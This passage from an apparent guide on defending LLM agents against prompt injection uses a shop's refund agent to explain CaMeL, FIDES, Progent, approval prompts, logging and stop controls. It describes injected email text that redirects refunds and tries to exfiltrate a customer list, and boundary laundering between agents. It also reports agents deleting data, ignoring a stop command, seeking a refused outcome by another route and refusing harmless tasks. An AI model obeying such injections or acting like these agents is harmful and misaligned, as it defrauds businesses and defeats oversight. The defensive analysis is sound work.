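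The rule addresses only the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta warns that it does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent may well have complied with the rule, since it apparently read no hostile text before deleting the database. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not suit some useful agents, such as background agents for which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

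### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. Their six patterns achieve this to different degrees, and each makes the agent less capable.

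| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a message to an entry in a fixed list, such as "send a link to the latest order", and never sees the result | Handle unlisted requests or discuss what a lookup found |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides on its tool calls before it reads any email | Add a step because of something it reads |
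| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each complaint and answers only yes or no to "Is the item broken?", and ordinary code counts the answers | Compare complaints or pass on details that do not fit the permitted answers |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees the email, while another reads the email but has no tools | Change its plan in response to the email's wording |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Deal with a case the program does not anticipate |
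| Context minimisation | The software turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes a reply | Respond to her tone or to details outside the query |

An agent limited to a fixed list of tools can still misuse them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can change the content of the email. Similarly, an agent that has committed to finding and moving files could move confidential files to a public folder.

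Most of the patterns protect against hostile text from third parties, but a customer-facing agent also has to resist manipulation by the customer. In one example, a buyer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the agent into a large discount. With context minimisation, the agent looks up the latest offers and then writes its answer without the buyer's message in its context, so the buyer's arguments can't affect the price it quotes.

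For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector, context minimisation or both. They also consider a classifier that rejects messages on other subjects, but a customer could get past it by combining a question about sofas with an unrelated request. An action selector is stricter because its software checks whether each message resembles a request on an approved list, so it will sometimes turn away an honest customer with an unusual problem.

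### A refund request in CaMeL

CaMeL is a code-then-execute design that also tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A planning model writes a program from the trusted request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks the company's policy before each tool call.

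Suppose the shop uses CaMeL for its overnight agent. The trusted request is the shop's standing instruction to handle complaints about damaged goods. A customer writes that her £40 lamp, order 4417, arrived broken. Her email also contains hidden instructions to refund order 9020, which belongs to an accomplice, and to send the customer list to an outside address.

The planning model sees the standing instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a program like this:

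```
email = read_email()
claim = quarantined_model("Find the order number and damage", email)
order = get_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.damage == "broken on arrival":
    issue_refund(order)
    send_approved_reply(order.customer)
```

The interpreter then runs it:

1. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from an outside sender.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an order number and a type of damage. The hidden text deceives this model, and it returns 9020.
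3. The interpreter records that this number came from the email. It looks up order 9020 and records that the result also depends on the email.
4. Before it issues the refund, it checks the shop's policy, which says that an order number taken from an email may lead to a refund only if the order belongs to the sender. Order 9020 belongs to someone else, so the interpreter blocks the call and an employee gets the case.

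The customer list is safe even without a policy, because the program has no line that sends it and the email cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Only the policy prevents the false refund, because the program does contain a refund step and the attacker just has to change the order number.

If the quarantined model had returned 4417, the shop would have refunded the £40. That is the right result if the lamp is broken, but a customer who is lying would also get the money, because the interpreter tracks where her claim came from and does not check whether it is true.

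### When several agents use CaMeL

Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection is not enough if the agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator never passed the database text to its own planning model, but it included the summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, and its planning model added a step that emailed the outsider.

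The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that a multi-agent system cannot guarantee control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted text and agents can freely include tool results in their requests to each other.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. Tool results must be sent as variables, which the receiving agent can use but its planning model cannot read. The shop's mail reader could then pass a complaint to the refund agent without turning the customer's words into instructions.

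### Labels on data: FIDES

CaMeL needs a complete program before it reads any data. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its next step after each tool call. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read it:

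readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose a customer and the support staff may read the customer's order history, but only the staff may read an internal note about suspected fraud. Then only the staff may read a summary that draws on both the history and the note.

The company's policies use these labels. One policy might allow important actions only if the decision to act came from trusted data. Another might allow the agent to send x to a group of recipients R only if:

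R ⊆ readers(x)

The second policy would stop the agent emailing the summary to the customer, even if an injection had persuaded the model to do so.

If the agent read every email directly, its whole context would become untrusted and the first policy would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs information about the contents, a separate model without tools can answer in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain a new instruction, so a company may decide to let it influence an action. But one bit is enough to determine whether the shop pays a refund, so the shop should choose these exceptions according to how much harm a wrong answer could do.

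### Rules on tool calls: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. Each rule specifies a tool and the values it may receive, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". Ordinary code checks each call and blocks any that no rule allows.

Writing rules for every possible task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This model could also fall for an injection. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can compare two sets of rules mathematically, to check every proposed change. If P is the set of tool calls the current rules allow and P′ is the set under the new rules, the change takes effect automatically only if:

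P′ ⊆ P

Any change that would allow more calls needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of changes did.

This makes Progent more flexible than a fixed plan. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can know which tools the agent needs until it has read the list. With Progent, the agent can read the list, ask for access to Slack and continue once someone agrees. The protection then depends on who or what gives the approval. Progent can also approve every change automatically, but a company that chose this setting would lose its protection against an attacker loosening the rules.

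*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not cover attacks that change the agent's written answer. The paper also warns that hand-written rules are prone to error. Progent has tools to find badly formed or overlapping rules, but they are unlikely to detect a valid rule that is too permissive.

### Separating applications: IsolateGPT

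IsolateGPT separates an agent's extensions from one another. According to Fu and colleagues, it runs untrusted extensions in isolated execution contexts. For the shop, this could mean that the courier's tool description never appears in the same context as the order database, so the description could not influence how the model uses the database.

The shop still needs to send the courier an order number and get a delivery status back. Each exchange creates a path between the isolated parts that an attack can travel along, as in boundary laundering. Isolation therefore works best when the parts exchange only a few values in a fixed format.

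### Security and completed tasks

The best comparison available comes from AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version built by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The models and settings differed, so the rows below should not be read as a ranking of the designs. AssetOpsBench is a separate test of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Design | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on completed tasks |
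|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent, no policies | 12.9% on MultiAgentDojo | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points lower on AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | 12.9% on MultiAgentDojo | 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points lower on AssetOpsBench |
| FIDES with policies | Not stated as one figure | 0% on AgentDojo | 6.3% lower than a basic agent, measured with policy checks off |
| Progent | 39.9% on AgentDojo | 1.0% | Little changed, according to Shi and colleagues |

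The CaMeL rows are averages for five models, and most of the improvement came from two older ones. When each agent had CaMeL, the success rate of attacks fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5's rate was only 1.5% without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this test could not measure what CaMeL adds to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune to stronger attackers.

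The policies matter as much as the design, since Costa and colleagues found that practical attacks still worked against FIDES when they switched off its policy checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when running on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. The basic agent was presumably subject to the same checks, which would have blocked many of its actions once it read untrusted content. If so, FIDES helps a company that has decided to enforce such policies get more work done, but it would probably complete fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

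Better models seem to lose less task completion. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models in the test, CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by 13.4 points rather than 21.6, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more than CaMeL did. A model's own caution can also reduce task completion. Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks even though they contained no attack, possibly because the setting resembled a security test.

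Most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it saw any data, and the data then required a step that the program did not contain. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested records and returned similar ones, which the program treated as correct. At the shop, a lookup might return a customer's latest order instead of the one she complained about, so the program should compare the two order numbers before it pays.

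A shop whose customers mostly want refunds, tracking and address changes can write programs for these cases in advance, so it would probably lose less than the average. This approach is much less suited to an employee's assistant that has to "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

### Limits in products and research software

Some products already have simpler limits that work regardless of what the model has read. For example, Railway added a deletion delay after the PocketOS incident, and Salesforce added a confirmation step in Slack after SalesBleed. Each limit covers only the action that had gone wrong.

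OpenAI's guide recommends controls of this kind more generally, including payment thresholds and separate approval for new commitments. It does not measure how many companies follow this advice.

Companies can already experiment with some of the research designs, though they would still have to write policies for their own tools and test them. Costa and colleagues published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two widely used toolkits for building agents. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents free software that lets a model propose actions, while the application around it decides whether to run them. The paper doesn't claim any formal guarantee of safety.

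### What can still go wrong

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all start from a trusted request. This suits an employee's assistant, where the employee gives the instructions and the danger comes from other people's text. On the shop's website, the person making the request may be the attacker. If the shop treated her message as the trusted request, CaMeL would plan whatever she asked for. The shop should instead make its own standing instruction the trusted request and treat her message as data, as in the refund example. It still needs tools tied to the customer's account.

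The company has to write its policies correctly. If the shop's refund policy checks who owns an order but not whether the shop has already refunded it, a customer can get a second refund without deceiving any model. An attacker who knows the design would probably look for such gaps rather than for persuasive wording.

The software that enforces the policies can also have flaws. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove how information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

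Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one such flaw. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an injury. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no", and the interpreter may label it as trusted because no line copied anything from the email, even though the email determined the value. An attacker could use a flaw like this to influence an action that should depend only on trusted data.

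Information can also leak through an agent's behaviour. If the agent replies differently to customers with a fraud note, a customer can work out whether she has one without reading it. Costa and colleagues do not claim to prevent such leaks, or leaks through timing and the size of network messages. A rule strict enough to stop all these leaks would prevent an agent from doing almost anything visible after it had read private data.

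CaMeL's original software had a related problem because it retried when a policy blocked a program. Someone who could observe the failures might learn a little from each one. If each attempt revealed the answer to one yes-or-no question, ten attempts could identify one value among 1,024. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, so it avoids this leak but leaves more tasks unfinished.

None of these designs can detect whether a permitted action is based on a false claim. A customer can get a refund by sending a photo of someone else's broken lamp, even when every label, rule and account check works correctly. The shop can limit the loss by capping refunds and the number of claims per account, much as it would if an employee handled the complaints.

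## Approval, logging and recovery

The shop can make its agent get an employee's permission before paying a refund. The employee sees an approval prompt, a short message that describes the next tool call and has buttons to allow or refuse it. If the prompt reads "Refund £40 for order 9020", she can check the amount, but she can't see that the order number came from hidden text in another customer's email.

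### What an approval prompt leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and an approval prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoice rows.

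They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
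| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The approval prompt also has to take its facts from software that records the actual tool call, because a hijacked agent can write a misleading description. Even when the details are accurate, the reader may learn little from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, where anyone who approves the command also approves whatever the script contains.

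People rarely notice on their own that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

### Why people stop reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But in an experiment Anthropic ran, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and saw a clearly dangerous command in one of their prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

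The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. But they had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to an employee's working day.

Anthropic used the experiment to argue for replacing most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

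Other evidence suggests that many people treat approval prompts as an obstacle. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but the study of agents and files found the same habit. In 80 of 290 reports of mishandled files, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

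### Every step or only some

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking users for approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decided when to ask | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent answering prompts and setting rules |
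|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the agent asked every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | About 40% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study, but participants finished it in about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue had little time to develop. Participants who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group may have differed from the others, because Yan did not assign all of its members at random.

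The model in this experiment considered the user's task and did not sort actions by reversibility, so the results do not show whether a company should require approval only for irreversible actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that works this way. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A second model judges doubtful cases, such as clicking a button.

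Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo would save employees time. As a rough example, suppose the shop's agent makes 200 tool calls a day, ten of them hard to undo. At 16.3 seconds each, approving every call would take an employee 54 minutes. Approving only the ten would take less than six minutes, even with the most informative prompt in the table from Hossain and colleagues. That prompt needs to include the earlier steps, because the employee would not have been asked to approve copying the invoice rows, which was reversible, before being asked to approve sending them.

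Errors can also build up between checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster when the agent asked them to check its work at selected points rather than only at the end. The study did not measure security.

An agent may seek the same outcome another way after a user refuses a request. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A refusal therefore needs to block the refused outcome, whichever tool the agent tries next.

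### What a log has to hold

Suppose the shop had no protection like CaMeL, and the hidden text in the lamp email made its agent refund order 9020. The payment system's access log would record that the support agent logged in with a valid token and refunded £40, within its limit. A legitimate refund would produce the same entry. Access logs are useful for detecting wrong passwords and attempts at forbidden actions, but this attack would involve neither.

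The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes a case in which an attacker breaks into a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

To reconstruct the lamp case, an investigator would need more:

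| What to record | What it reveals about the refund |
|---|---|
| The source of each text in the context | The order number came from a sender who does not own the order |
| The model version, its settings and the system prompt | Whether the problem began with an update |
| The tool call, with every value in it | What the agent requested, whatever it told the customer |
| The agent's identity, the person it acted for and the token | Whose authority it used, and which token to cancel |
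| The result | Whether the money left, and where it went |
| Any approval prompt and the answer | Whether the employee could have spotted the problem |

The log must also contain the model's output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different action. If several agents took part, their records need a shared task number, or the investigator may not be able to match them.

The agent should not be able to change its own log. The six agencies recommend denying it write access and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises companies to rely on logs from the system that receives the agent's requests. He also cites an incident in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police, which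 went undetected for 72 days. A company that took that long to notice an incident and deleted its logs after 60 days would have little left to examine.

Full logs are large and contain customers' messages. The shop could delete the text of conversations sooner than the record of tool calls, but then it could not trace an older injection to its source.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

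How the shop recovers depends on what the agent did. The shop can compensate for some actions, such as a payment it has to ask someone to return, but it cannot undo them.

| Type of action | Example | Recovery | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes a customer's email address | Restore the old address from a saved record | A password reset that someone made in the meantime |
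| Compensable | The agent refunds the wrong person | Ask for the money back, or bear the loss | The cost, if that person refuses |
| Final | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | Warn the customers and limit further harm | The stranger's copy |

Delaying an irreversible action can give people time to cancel it. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a storage volume, and the shop could hold the agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay helps only if a person learns of the action in time and the agent cannot shorten the wait.

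Backups should be protected by a login that the agent does not have and cannot find. PocketOS lost access to its recent backups because Railway stored them with the data that the agent deleted. The shop's backups should also include the agent's memory and settings, so that staff can restore a version from before an attack. Staff should practise restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Backups cannot recover lost money or make a leaked secret private again.

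### A tested way to stop the agent

Typing "stop" into the chat is not a reliable control, as Summer Yue found when her agent went on deleting emails. The stop has to work outside the model:

1. The shop's software halts current tasks and switches off the triggers, so that the next email does not start the agent again.
2. Staff cancel the agent's tokens, including any it passed to other agents or tools.
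3. They save the logs, context and memory before cleaning anything up.
4. Before a restart, they check that the logs, monitoring, network limits and stop control work.

The last two steps resemble advice that US agencies published in October 2026 for companies testing advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises that advice. The shop should rehearse the whole sequence and measure how long it takes. If the agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, a ten-minute delay allows another 200.

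### Agents the security team does not know about

These controls don't help with an agent the company has no record of. An employee can install a connector on a laptop or allow an outside assistant to read a work mailbox, and a department can build an agent in software the company already pays for. If the agent uses an employee's login, its actions look like the employee's own.

The six agencies recommend a register of approved agents, each with its own identity. The company regularly compares the register with the agents actually running and denies access to any unlisted ones. This works for agents that identify themselves. To find the others, the security team can review which outside applications hold tokens for company accounts, which extensions staff have installed and which computers contact AI providers. All three checks could miss an agent that an employee runs at home with a copied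 password.

An agent that a company knows about can also run with settings that nobody approved. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. This figure covers users in general and does not show how many employers knew the prompts were off. Administrators can set a default for the whole organisation.

### What official guidance asks

Companies that deploy agents can draw on several official documents from 2025 and 2026. Some of the American documents use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

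| Document | What it asks of a deploying company | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft, December 2025 | Fit AI risks into its existing security programme, using suggested priorities | No, it is a draft for comment |
| Guidance from six cyber agencies, May 2026 | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, require approval for high-impact actions, keep a register and logs, and prepare to roll back | No, it is advice |
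| Incident practices from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Prepare to detect, stop, investigate and report an agent's uninstructed actions | No, it is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents |
| NIST's design tenets for agent identity, October 2026 | Give each agent its own identity, minimal and revocable access, and a record it cannot alter | No, it is a blog post setting out a starting blueprint |

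The May guidance is the most useful of these for the shop, but also the hardest to follow in full. An agent that can take over customers' accounts is not doing low-risk work, so the shop would first have to limit the agent's tools.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October incident practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The definition therefore excludes an agent hijacked through prompt injection, although the same steps for stopping an agent would help.

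Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet all of the principles. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes that earlier draft as a common language for managers and technical staff, organised around NIST's existing security framework.

Voluntary guidance does not replace a company's legal duties. Meta, for example, reported the Instagram takeovers under Maine's data breach procedure.

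### Who repairs a reported flaw

In SalesBleed, the model followed instructions in a web form, Salesforce's check let a dangerous address through, and the agent in the demonstration could search more records than its task required. The model's developer could train the model to follow such instructions less often, but only Salesforce, which runs the platform, could repair the check. The deploying company could restrict the agent's access without waiting for either of them.

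Some flaws fall between them. LayerX's attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which Anthropic declined to fix, did not need a bug in either extension.

Such cases may never receive a CVE number. A CVE number identifies a specific flaw in a product, so that customers can check whether they have the repaired version. This works for mcp-remote, whose developers could correct the code that ran hidden commands, but much less well for a model's general tendency to follow instructions in outside text, which no update removes completely. Excessive permissions that a company has granted do not qualify, because they are not a flaw in a product that others use.

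Vendors often assign the CVE numbers for their own products, so behaviour that a vendor considers intended may not get one. ServiceNow considered agents recruiting each other to be intended behaviour and clarified its documentation instead. A security team that watched only for new CVE numbers could easily have missed the setting it needed to change.

A customer harmed by the shop's agent will probably complain to the shop, no matter who made the model. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer. Before buying an agent, the shop should therefore make sure the contract states who receives reports of flaws, how quickly the supplier must respond and which logs the supplier will hand over after an incident.
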